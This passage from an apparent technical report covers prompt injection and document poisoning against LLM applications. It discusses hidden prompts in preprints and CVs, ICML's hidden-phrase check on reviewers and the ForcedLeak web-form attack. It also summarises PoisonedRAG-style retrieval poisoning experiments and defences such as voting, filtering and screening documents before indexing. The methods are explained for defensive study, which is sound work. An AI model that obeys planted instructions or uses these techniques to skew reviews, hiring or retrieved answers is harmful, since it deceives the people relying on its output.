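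Much hidden text has a legitimate purpose. Scanning software often places an invisible layer of recognised words over the page image so that people can search it. Accessible PDFs contain picture descriptions for screen readers. Persian and Hindi use some of the invisible characters that Barach's detector looks for. Comparing the extracted text with the rendered page will flag many of these cases along with the deceptive ones, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive.

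### Hidden prompts in research papers

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review, contained hidden prompts telling AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. Most of the papers were about computer science, according to The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers*. The newspaper saw one paper with the instruction in white type just below the abstract.

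iAfrica reports that a Waseda professor defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI despite conference bans. Other authors admitted that it crossed a line and withdrew their papers, according to FirstPrinciples.

The professor's defence would be more convincing if the prompts had exposed the lazy reviewers. A prompt that asks for praise leaves the AI-written review in place and biases it in the author's favour. One author who had hidden a prompt told Philosophy News that it had to be secret because a reviewer who noticed it could easily work around it. That is true, but a prompt that makes the model insert a telltale phrase needs the same secrecy, and it would reveal that the reviewer had used AI without changing the verdict.

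Conference rules now draw roughly this distinction. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, classes hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct in its 2026 policy. Philosophy News reports that ICML, another leading conference, accepts hidden prompts meant to detect AI use by reviewers.

### How far a hidden prompt moves a review

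The prompts in the real preprints may have had little effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one, and the model ignored its request not to mention negatives. The model rated the paper very highly, but it gave a similar rating without the prompt.

Keuper's experiment shows that language models often rate papers generously even without an injected note. He had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and counted ratings of "borderline accept" or better. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them to 94% of the papers with no injected note. A note asking for a favourable review raised Gemini's figure to 100%, but it was already too high for the note's effect to be measured well. A note asking for an unfavourable review gave clearer evidence, lowering the figure to zero. GPT-5-mini went from 54% to 100% with the favourable note and to zero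 with the unfavourable one. Three of the ten models barely reacted to the notes, but they also often gave scores that weren't on the conference's scale, so they may just be bad at following instructions.

Li and colleagues used the font trick to hide an instruction at the start of 898 papers from three conferences, and had 12 models review each paper with and without it. The table shows how many of the papers that a model scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction rose to at least 8 with it.

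| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

Even large percentages can represent few papers. Gemini 3 Flash had already given 8 or more to about 87% of the ICLR 2025 papers, so its 62.6% applies only to the rest, or roughly 25 papers out of 300. An earlier study, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), found that a hidden prompt raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21.

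Li and colleagues also say that the hidden instruction softened the written criticism, because many reviews contained fewer negative points. This is weak evidence because the measure counts only decreases, and two reviews of the same paper often differ by one or two negative points in either direction. The number also fell in about a third of GPT-5.4's reviews, although its scores hardly moved.

The two studies seem to disagree about GPT-5-mini. Its acceptance rate rose by 46 percentage points in Keuper's test, but only 10–20% of its low scores rose in Li and colleagues' test. The wording may explain this, because Li and colleagues used a stock command to disregard earlier instructions, which OpenAI may well have trained its newer models to resist. Keuper merely called the paper good and asked for high scores, in a note placed before the paper in the user's message, so the model could have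 taken it for the reviewer's own opinion. If the wording does explain the difference, GPT-5.4's low figures show resistance to one familiar phrase, and a politer request might work better.

Keuper found that Gemini's web version didn't read hidden text, but Li and colleagues changed the scores given by three Gemini models that they accessed through Google's API. Their font trick may also explain the difference, if it reached the models where white text would not. A conference can't judge its exposure from the model's name alone, because exposure also depends on how the conference's software reads PDFs.

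### How ICML caught its own reviewers

ICML 2026 let reviewers choose between a policy that banned LLMs entirely and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organisers assigned the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was fine. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then hid instructions in the submitted PDFs to see who broke the ban.

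For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. They added invisible text to the PDF instructing any LLM to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both phrases by coincidence. People also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden text.

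The organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs had used them in 795 reviews. They deleted those reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because each had been submitted on the condition that a designated person review others' work, and that person was among the 506. The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use LLMs, so the share among those who had agreed not to must have been higher.

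The count is also a minimum, because the method was public for nearly the whole review period and a reviewer could avoid detection by deleting the phrases or rewriting the text. Agarwal and colleagues think it may have caught only the most careless offenders, who pasted a chatbot's answer straight into the form.

The Transmitter (2026) reports that researchers disagree about hidden prompts. One critic, Atito, calls them a "poor mechanism" that won't solve peer review's larger problems and puts too much blame on reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, considers them feasible and says researchers showed overwhelming support.

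ICML's operation is also the best evidence that hidden text works outside a laboratory. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most frontier models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, and 795 real reviews later contained the requested wording. This is weaker evidence that an author could use hidden text to get a better score, because there is little reason for a model to refuse to include a harmless phrase, whereas a demand for praise openly conflicts with the reviewer's task.

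### How many CVs contain hidden text

Job applicants were hiding keywords in CVs before chatbots existed, hoping that recruitment software would match them to the job. According to The Star (2025), hidden prompts addressed to AI models spread rapidly in 2025. The newspaper also reports that ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, detects hidden text in around 100,000 CVs a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Max Leaming, who heads the firm's AI work, said in The Independent that the 10% applied to CVs scanned by a new system, and that the share of all CVs was probably a "single digit percentage".

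Greenhouse, whose software processes around 300 million CVs a year, found white text in only 1% of them in the first half of 2025, according to The Interview Guys' *41% of Job Seekers Are Hiding Secret Text in Their Resumes*. ManpowerGroup's figure covers hidden text in general, so the two figures may measure different things.

The most detailed count is also close to 1%. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ. Software first searched for text too small or too faint to see and flagged about 2% of the CVs. A language model then judged whether each hidden passage was a deliberate attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as decoration or a watermark left by a file converter. It classed the hidden text as deliberate in 2,030 CVs, about half of those flagged.

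The researchers call this a conservative lower bound, but errors could have made it too high or too low. Their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the detections were wrong, which would remove some 280 CVs from the count. They also checked 100 CVs that two detectors had passed as clean and found no hidden text. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a sample of 100 would still come out clean 37% of the time if 1% of the passed CVs contained hidden text.

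Over 90% of the hidden passages were keywords or other professional content, most often lists of skills. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues count these as prompt injection along with hidden instructions, but a hidden list of programming languages contains no instruction to a model, and it may be true. By their percentages, only about 140 of the 196,682 CVs (0.07%) contained hidden instructions. Duke University's article about the study, Kingery (2026), *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, obscures this by describing the hidden text in the whole 1% of CVs as "concealed instructions".

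Kingery also reports that the number of such CVs the platform received rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Their share fell over the same period, from around 1.5% to around 1%, so the platform must have been handling roughly ten times as many CVs overall by the end. In a second set of CVs going back to 2019, the share was 0.6–0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and was back at 0.67% by late 2025. The researchers suspect that applicants have become more cautious as employers have learned to look for hidden text.

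Some applicants may not know that their CVs contain hidden text. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some people may have used templates that already contained it. An employer who automatically rejects every flagged CV may therefore turn away honest applicants.

### Whether hidden text changes the ranking

The hireEZ study didn't test whether the hidden text helped anyone, partly to avoid harming real applicants. In Fortune (2024), Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic of ManpowerGroup said that white text works but might account for 10% or 15% of the difference between an accepted CV and a rejected one. This was an executive's estimate about systems that look for keywords.

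*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of instructions and praise added to CVs. Two models ranked ten invented applicants for an IT support job, whose CVs differed only in years of experience. The team then added either a sentence praising one candidate or a command to rank that candidate first, and compared the new ranking with the original. They did not hide the text visually, so the experiment measures how a model responds to such text once software has extracted it.

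| Candidate with the added text | Model | Places gained, praise | Places gained, command | Most places possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Less experienced, in a mixed group | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Less experienced, in a mixed group | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.6 | 7 |

The last column shows how many places a candidate would rise on average if they always ended up first. Among ten equal candidates, the average starting place is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. In the mixed group, five candidates had ten years' experience and five had five years'. If the model ranked purely by experience, the less experienced candidates would start in eighth place on average.

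With the command, DeepSeek raised the less experienced candidate by an average of 6.5 places out of a possible 7, so that candidate usually came first or second, ahead of people with twice the experience. Baxi and colleagues understate this result when they conclude that added text can "occasionally" lift a weaker candidate over a stronger one. The added text had less effect on GPT-4o-mini, and plain praise had almost none.

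The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick. With DeepSeek, it almost vanished once about 80% of the CVs contained the added text, since the model can't rank everyone first. Far fewer real applicants use the trick. If about 1% of CVs contain hidden text of any kind, a candidate who adds a command will usually be the only one in the pile to do so, which is when it helps most.

This may not carry over to real applications, because many recruitment systems don't give a model ten whole CVs to rank. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that modern screening software typically sorts a CV into fields such as skills and education before scoring it. A hidden command may be lost at that step, while a hidden keyword lands in the skills field and counts towards the score. That could be why most applicants who hide text choose keywords, a method Baxi and colleagues didn't test. A recruiter often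 makes the final decision, as at hireEZ, but may look closely only at the CVs the software ranked near the top.

### A form field as an upload

An attacker can attack an LLM application without uploading a file if a web form passes its contents to the application. In September 2025, Noma Security described ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's AI agent system, Agentforce. The attacker submitted text through a public sales form.

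A comments field on a web form can hold several paragraphs, and the application may store them in the customer database next to records that employees wrote. If a salesperson asks an agent to summarise the week's enquiries, the agent reads whatever strangers typed while it has the salesperson's access to other customers' records. Copilot read the EchoLeak email in much the same way.

Hidden text matters less in web forms. A form field usually holds plain text, without fonts, colours or page edges that could hide an instruction, so an employee who opened the record would see the instruction in full. The attacker relies on the agent reading the record before an employee does, or on no employee reading it at all.

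A company can restrict some fields, for example by accepting only digits and a few symbols in a telephone number. It can't do the same for the box where customers describe what they want, because a legitimate enquiry may contain almost any sentence.

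## Laboratory tests of poisoned document stores

An attacker's text in a company's document store competes with everything else the store holds on the subject. Incident reports rarely show that competition. Aurascape, for example, couldn't show what the assistant would have answered without the planted pages. In a laboratory, researchers fill the store themselves and know the right answer to every question. They can ask the same questions with and without the planted texts, and change one thing at a time, such as the number of those texts. But they have to assume that the attacker has already got the text into the store.

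### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Most of this research builds on the experiment in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which named two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the top k passages, and the generation condition is that it leads the model to the attacker's answer. The researchers checked the generation condition by giving a model the planted text alone, reasoning that a text that works alone is more likely to work among others.

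In the main version of the attack, the attacker can't read the store or query the retriever or the model. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and adds five texts to the store. Zou and colleagues did this for 100 questions from each of three standard collections: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one passage. The application retrieved five passages per question, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers.

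| Collection | Texts in the store | Correct answers before the attack | Planted share of retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 89% | 91% |

Seven other models, including GPT-4, gave the attacker's answer 88–98% of the time. The size of the store made little difference, as in the tests by Chang, Bao and colleagues. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded 94–100% of the time.

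The attack succeeded in large part because nearly every passage the model received came from the attacker, so the prompt seldom contained a true account alongside the false one. When the application retrieved more than five passages, the prompt included more legitimate ones and the success rate fell. On HotpotQA, the rate fell to 41% with 50 passages, which is still high given that only about five of the 50 were planted.

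Zou and colleagues also tested texts that met only one of the conditions. Texts that only repeated the question almost always reached the top five search results, but they produced the attacker's answer just 2–6% of the time. False statements written with no special effort to rank well succeeded on 57% of MS-MARCO questions, 69% of Natural Questions and all the HotpotQA questions. An attacker can therefore often succeed by writing clear false paragraphs about the right subject, without knowing how the search system works.

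The attack had almost no effect on questions it didn't target. When the researchers asked 1,000 such questions, the planted texts turned up for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. A company that checks its assistant against a general set of test questions would probably not notice the attack.

More elaborate applications did somewhat better. Two designs that assess the retrieved passages before using them gave the attacker's answer 73–87% of the time, and an agent that could search repeatedly did so 52–72% of the time. Simple defences helped little. Rewording the user's question before the search left the attack's success rate at 79–93%, and removing exact duplicates didn't change it.

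### One document instead of five

An attacker may get only one chance to add a document, and five texts answering the same question are easier to notice than one. Later studies, such as *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), therefore limited the attacker to one planted text per question.

Attacking with a single document is harder. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *One Shot Dominance* that models are more likely to give an answer that several passages repeat, and one that agrees with what they learned in training. They wrote documents designed to overcome both tendencies and tested them on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The tests used the same 300 questions as PoisonedRAG, the full original document stores and five retrieved passages. The average success rate was 77.8% on Natural Questions, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 87.0% on HotpotQA.

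The planted document in this test usually shared the prompt with four honest passages, but these may not all have contradicted it, because a passage can be about the right subject without containing the answer. The scoring in *One Shot Dominance* may also overstate the result slightly, because it counts any response that contains the attacker's answer, even if the response rejects that answer. PoisonedRAG used the same rule, and its manual scoring of the main attack was within five percentage points of the automatic scoring.

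*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 86–91% on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO, again with one document per question. In the same test, PoisonedRAG's method had success rates of 22–46% when limited to one document.

In its MS-MARCO results, the attack whose documents were retrieved more often produced the attacker's answer less often. With PoisonedRAG's method, at least one planted document reached the top five for 88% of the questions, but the models gave the attacker's answer to no more than 43%. With ToxicRAG's method, planted documents were retrieved for only 66% of the questions, yet the models gave the attacker's answer to 61–63%. When a ToxicRAG document was retrieved, it changed the answer in more than 90% of cases. A team that measured only retrieval would have wrongly rated PoisonedRAG's method as the more effective attack.

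These percentages are weaker evidence about large stores than those from *One Shot Dominance*. Lu and colleagues drew on collections of millions of documents but indexed only the genuine passages linked to their test questions. The Natural Questions store held 115–127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so the attacker had written almost half of it. The MS-MARCO store held 9,139 genuine passages, and the attack's success rate was lowest there. All four models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

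The results also vary between runs. With what appear to be the same settings, ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions in the main comparison and 71% in a later comparison of retrievers. That 17-percentage-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival method in any test, which ranged from 0 to 11 points. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each test once and can't guarantee that every method faced the same questions. The experiment is poor evidence that ToxicRAG beats the other methods, though it is still reasonable evidence that one document can be enough.

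### Which incidents fit the experiments

The attackers in these experiments know the question and can write to the store. Their success also depends on how many unpoisoned passages address the same question.

Attackers can often predict the question they need to target, and the PoisonedRAG result with reworded questions suggests that they don't need its exact wording. Scammers can assume that people will ask how to reach an airline, and a job applicant knows that the recruiter's system will ask how well the CV fits the job. Changing what a chatbot says about a whole war is harder. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of the 64 attack papers deal with attacks that don't depend on a fixed question or record, including some that steal data, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers do. Researchers have therefore mostly tested defences against attackers with a specific question in mind.

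Whether an attacker could get write access is harder to judge in a laboratory, and ToxicRAG explicitly excludes this question from its evaluation. For a store built from Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of the articles. On the open web, the scammers who uploaded PDFs to university sites had the access they needed. Germain and the Pravda network also had it, because they published on their own sites.

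The amount of honest content competing with the planted text varies more between cases than any other factor. Germain's hot-dog article had no such competition at first. The Pravda network's claims about laboratories in Armenia also faced almost none, unlike its claims about NATO troops in Ukraine.

The fake support numbers are probably the best match for the attack in PoisonedRAG. The scammers predicted the question and posted the same number on several sites, so planted pages could make up most of what the model received. Some airlines also made their real number hard to find. But a web search engine chose the pages, so the laboratory's 90% success rates are not a good estimate for the live web.

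A company's private document store resembles the experimental setups more closely, but there is less evidence of real attacks on such stores. EchoLeak, GeminiJack and ReLeak were researchers' demonstrations, and they relied on instructions to steal data, not on false facts. The invented notice about Harlow Printing's bank account shows what a false-content attack could look like. The experiments make such an attack plausible, but they can't show how often anyone tries one.

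### Letting each passage vote

When a model reads all the retrieved passages in one prompt, a single persuasive passage can influence how it treats the others. RobustRAG, a defence that Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers by the keywords they share. As in a plain vote, each poisoned passage can change only one of the answers being combined.

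Suppose an application retrieves ten passages and the model answers from each one separately. Six passages lead it to answer A, two lead it to answer B, and two don't contain an answer, so the model abstains. A wins the vote 6 to 2. If an attacker replaces one of the passages supporting A with one supporting B, A still wins 5 to 3. If the attacker replaces two, the vote is tied 4 to 4.

Each planted passage can take at most one vote from the leading answer and give one to its closest rival. If the leading answer is ahead by m votes and the attacker controls t of the passages, the answer is therefore safe as long as

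2t < m

Here m is 4, so the vote is guaranteed to survive one planted passage but not two. This holds whatever the planted passage says, because the model reads each passage separately and each counts only once. An attacker who wants an answer C that no honest passage gives would need to replace three passages just to tie, leaving three votes for A, three for C and two for B.

The guarantee fails if the attacker controls most of the passages. In PoisonedRAG's main test, an average of more than four of the five retrieved passages were planted, so voting would usually have chosen the false answer by a wide margin.

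Voting also fails when only one passage contains the true answer. With one vote for the true answer and nine abstentions, replacing one abstaining passage with a planted one produces a 1 to 1 tie, and replacing two lets the false answer win 2 to 1. This happens in data voids and is common in company records, where the correct account number may appear in a single supplier file.

Splitting documents into overlapping chunks can weaken the vote further, because a false sentence that appears in two chunks of one document can count as two votes. An application should therefore count one vote per document, however many chunks it retrieves from that document. Copies of the same text on different websites cause a similar problem and are harder to recognise.

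Voting can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks, because some questions need facts from several passages. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested RobustRAG with three models. On HotpotQA, accuracy without an attack fell from 71–76% to 55–57%. It fell much less on MS-MARCO, and one model improved from 82% to 87%. RobustRAG also took 2.4–3.6 seconds per question, compared with about half a second for an undefended system, because the model has to answer once for every passage.

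### Removing suspicious passages

Another approach is to remove suspicious passages and give the rest to the model in one prompt. Two defences published in 2026 do this in different ways.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three filters. One groups the retrieved passages by similarity, using a different embedding model from the retriever's, and keeps the largest group. Another detects passages whose opening closely repeats the question. The last, which is optional, uses a language model to check whether each passage contradicts the model's existing knowledge.

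RAGSentinel looks for passages that disagree with the majority. It gives a separate, smaller model the question alone and then the question with each passage, and records how each passage changes the smaller model's internal numbers. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and looks for the centre c of what remains:

c = the point x that minimises Σ‖x − zᵢ‖

where zᵢ is the remaining change caused by passage i. This centre is called the geometric median, and a few extreme values barely move it. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the median is 3 while the average is 22. RAGSentinel drops passages that lie far from the centre or from their nearest neighbours, and passes on at most half of those retrieved.

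Both teams used the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions from each of the three collections. The TRIS figures are for GPT-3.5 with 50 retrieved passages and five planted texts per question. The RAGSentinel figures are for Mistral-7B with ten retrieved passages, one of them planted.

| Defence and collection | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Correct answers, no attack or defence | Correct answers, attacked and defended |
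|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIS, Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
| TRIS, HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| TRIS, MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |
| RAGSentinel, Natural Questions | 40% | 4% | 71% | 63% |
| RAGSentinel, HotpotQA | 60% | 9% | 73% | 63% |
| RAGSentinel, MS-MARCO | 34% | 5% | 82% | 77% |

The TRIS results depend heavily on how PoisonedRAG's main version writes its planted texts, each of which begins with the question. The filter that looks for this cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4% by itself. Bin Munir and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the defence and reworded the planted texts. The filter caught almost none of these, and with the optional check switched off, the attack succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions and 44% of HotpotQA questions. Switching the check on lowered the success rate on Natural Questions to 15%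 and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16–19 seconds per question. The researchers didn't test an attacker who also knew which embedding model the filter used.

Bin Munir and colleagues report other weaknesses. They expected the separate embedding model to improve the grouping, but the retriever's own model gave statistically indistinguishable results. With only five retrieved passages, the number PoisonedRAG used, TRIS failed and the attack succeeded 85–93% of the time. They also withdrew any claim to beat a well-tuned RobustRAG, which held the attack's success rate to 6.7% on Natural Questions and 3.3% on HotpotQA in a test of only 30 questions.

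The optional check in TRIS can work only if the model learned something about the subject in training. On ten questions about events after its training, the model abstained on every passage, so only the other filters could screen them. A model is unlikely to have learned a supplier's bank account details in training, so the check would add little protection for many company records.

Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how RAGSentinel worked and chose planted texts to get past its individual steps. The success rate rose only modestly, for instance from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. But these attackers didn't have access to the smaller model that measures the passages. A real attacker who guessed that the system used the default model, BGE-M3, could download it and test planted texts against it. The paper doesn't establish how well that attack would work.

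RAGSentinel is mathematically guaranteed to pass on only genuine passages if planted passages make up less than half of those retrieved, the genuine ones point in roughly the same direction, and every planted one lies far enough from every genuine one. An operator can't check the last condition without knowing which passages are planted. In the tests, the attack succeeded less than 14% of the time when one or two of the ten passages were planted. With four or more, false answers outnumbered correct ones. PoisonedRAG usually plants five texts, which would make up half of the ten retrieved passages, too many for the guarantee to hold.

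With no attack, RAGSentinel lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 15 points on HotpotQA and 14 on MS-MARCO. Quan and colleagues call the loss negligible, which is fair for some of the model and dataset combinations they tested but not for those two.

Quan and colleagues say that a false claim leaves a trace in the smaller model that careful wording can't erase. However, RAGSentinel measures disagreement with the other passages, and a true passage can disagree with them too. If Harlow Printing really changes banks, its single notice will contradict several years of invoices with the old account number. Voting would favor the old number, and RAGSentinel might remove the notice. Neither team's main tests show how often this would happen, because they used questions with settled answers. For facts that change, such as prices and bank details,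 an application could show the employee both versions with their dates instead of silently dropping one.

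## Screening documents before they are indexed

Voting on passages or filtering them after retrieval leaves the poisoned document in the store, where it can be retrieved again for a later question. Operators can also check documents before indexing them, but researchers have paid this stage little attention. Of the four defences that Xu and colleagues place mainly at this stage, two help an operator trace a wrong answer to the passage that caused it. The other two, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, deal with admission and provenance. Operators therefore have to rely largely on vendors' designs, official guidance and tests of individual checks.

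### Who can add or change the document

Before the pipeline opens a file, it can check who supplied it. Requiring a login ties each upload to an account, but the account's owner may not have written the file. If an accounts clerk saves a PDF from Harlow Printing, the invented supplier, in a shared folder, the upload log lists only the clerk, a trusted employee. The pipeline should record the clerk as the uploader and Harlow as the claimed author, and treat the PDF as an outsider's document. A login doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen an account, and a company that invites CVs from the public can do little more than confirm that an applicant's email address works.

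An operator can approve a list of web domains from which the pipeline may fetch documents. NSA, CISA and partners' *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls such judgements about web-crawled data "ad-hoc and insufficient". As the PDFs at Michigan and Rutgers show, a trusted domain is weak evidence that a file is safe if strangers can upload files there. It is safer to approve only the parts of a site that are editable by its staff alone, which may include a university's exam regulations but not its shared drive. AWS's *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline*, a design published by Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends asking who can edit a source and notes that anyone can edit a Wikipedia page.

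An attacker can also buy an approved domain after it expires. A minimum domain age would block many newly registered lookalike sites, but it may not block this domain, which may keep its old registration date. The operator should therefore recheck the list of approved domains from time to time, especially when a site's owner or subject suddenly changes.

RAND's *Data Provenance* recommends trust filters and content scoring so that a RAG system uses only vetted documents. A score is more useful than a yes or no because it can help the operator decide how thoroughly to check a document later. A company's own travel policy might need only a quick check, while an attachment from an unknown sender would get every check.

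### Checking and rebuilding the file

A file whose name ends in ".pdf" may not be a PDF. The pipeline should identify each file's type from its contents and reject the file if the type doesn't match the extension, so that an attacker can't choose which program opens a file by renaming it. AWS also advises customers to scan files for malware before adding them to a knowledge base.

The malware scan protects the computers that process the file, but it does little to keep false information out of the application's answers. Harlow's false bank notice, like most clickbait PDFs, contains no malware and would pass the scan.

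The pipeline can then rebuild the file without scripts, embedded files and macros, which are small programs inside office documents. This removes active content that the malware scan missed, but leaves any false statements in the text. Rebuilding may also remove things that employees need, such as a spreadsheet's formulas, so the company should keep the original where the application can't read it.

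### Comparing the extracted text with the visible page

To keep hidden text out of the index, the pipeline can convert each page to an image and run OCR on the image. Keuper found that at least one OCR product still picks up hidden text when it is given the PDF itself, so an operator should test the pipeline by submitting a file that contains a harmless sentence in white type and then searching the index for that sentence.

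Some pipelines index only the OCR text. This removes white, tiny and off-page text, and it defeats the custom font trick because the index holds what the reader sees. But OCR makes mistakes, such as misreading a digit in an account number, and it loses the picture descriptions that accessible PDFs contain for screen readers. OCR also reads words inside pictures, so a visible instruction in a photograph can reach the index when ordinary extraction would have skipped it.

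The alternative is to compare the two versions and flag documents in which they differ, which preserves the evidence that someone hid something. Suppose a 1,200-word CV contains 40 hidden words and OCR misreads 2% of the visible ones, or about 24. The comparison finds about 64 mismatches, but a poor scan of a CV with no hidden text could easily produce as many. The hidden words are consecutive, whereas the misread words are scattered, so the pipeline should look for long runs of missing words, not just count mismatches. Even a long run may be innocent, such as a picture description or hidden text that came with a CV template.

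OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, part of a widely used, volunteer-written list of security risks, gives the example of a CV containing hidden white text. It recommends "text extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content". A tool has to do these two things separately, because ignoring formatting turns white text into ordinary text and discards the colours, sizes and positions needed to detect that it was hidden.

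For web pages, the pipeline can remove hidden and off-screen elements from the HTML before extracting the text. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tested this defence along with Unicode normalisation, and models followed planted instructions most often when the pipeline used neither.

Unicode gives every character a number, and characters that look alike often have different numbers. Normalisation replaces variants with a standard form, so a filter searching for a phone number also finds it when it's written in unusual digits. NFKC, a common normalisation method, doesn't by itself remove the usual zero-width characters or turn a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin letter it resembles, although *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* describes it as removing invisible characters and lookalike letters. A pipeline needs separate steps for zero-width characters and lookalike letters.

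Normalisation can also damage legitimate text. NFKC turns 10² into 102, and removing every invisible character would misspell words in Persian. An operator can avoid this by running the checks on a normalised copy and indexing the original wording, minus any invisible characters that the document's language doesn't use. The detectors should also examine the original wording, because the model will read that version.

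### Detectors for planted instructions

Once the text is clean, the pipeline can pass it to a classifier that estimates how likely it is to contain instructions meant for an AI system. Some classifiers are small language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. Others are general models, such as GPT-6 Astra, prompted to check whether the document contains an injection. The pipeline holds any document that scores above a chosen threshold.

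An instruction detector can't recognise a plain false statement such as Harlow's notice. It would also have passed the scammers' support numbers, Germain's hot-dog ranking and most of the Pravda network's articles. Xu and colleagues likewise note that detecting prompt injection doesn't by itself prevent a RAG document store from being poisoned.

Even for instructions, a detector that looks accurate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100,000 documents are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones will flag 9.5 malicious documents on average and about 1,000 clean ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that really are malicious, is

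precision = (m × d) / (m × d + (1 − m) × f)

where m is the share of documents that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here it comes to 0.9%. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each flagged file would work for about 50 hours to find nine or ten malicious ones.

If source checks first narrow the pool to 5,000 documents that still include all 10 malicious ones, the same detector flags, on average, 9.5 malicious documents and about 50 clean ones. Precision rises to 16% and the review takes about three hours, because there are fewer clean documents to flag by mistake, even though the detector's error rates are the same.

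| Share of documents with a planted instruction | Precision at 10% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in a million, as on the web pages searched by Khodayari and colleagues | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 0.01%, as in the full pool | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| 0.07%, as in the CVs at hireEZ | 0.7% | 6.2% | 40% |
| 0.2%, as in the narrowed pool | 1.9% | 16% | 66% |

The drawback of narrowing the pool is that the detector never examines the other 95,000 documents. If four of the ten malicious files came from sources the operator trusts, the detector would find 5.7 on average instead of 9.5. Planted instructions can reach trusted sources, as in Håkon Måløy's test of Copilot in Word, where they spread to a report that the company had produced itself. An operator could reduce the risk by also running the detector on trusted documents, with a much higher threshold.

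A second detector could also reduce false alarms. It would clear all but about 10 of the 1,000 wrongly flagged documents if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, but detectors tend to misjudge the same texts. About half of the matches in Khodayari and colleagues' phrase search were false alarms, including tutorials and articles about prompt injection. A company's own security training manual could easily set off both detectors.

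### What tests of detectors have found

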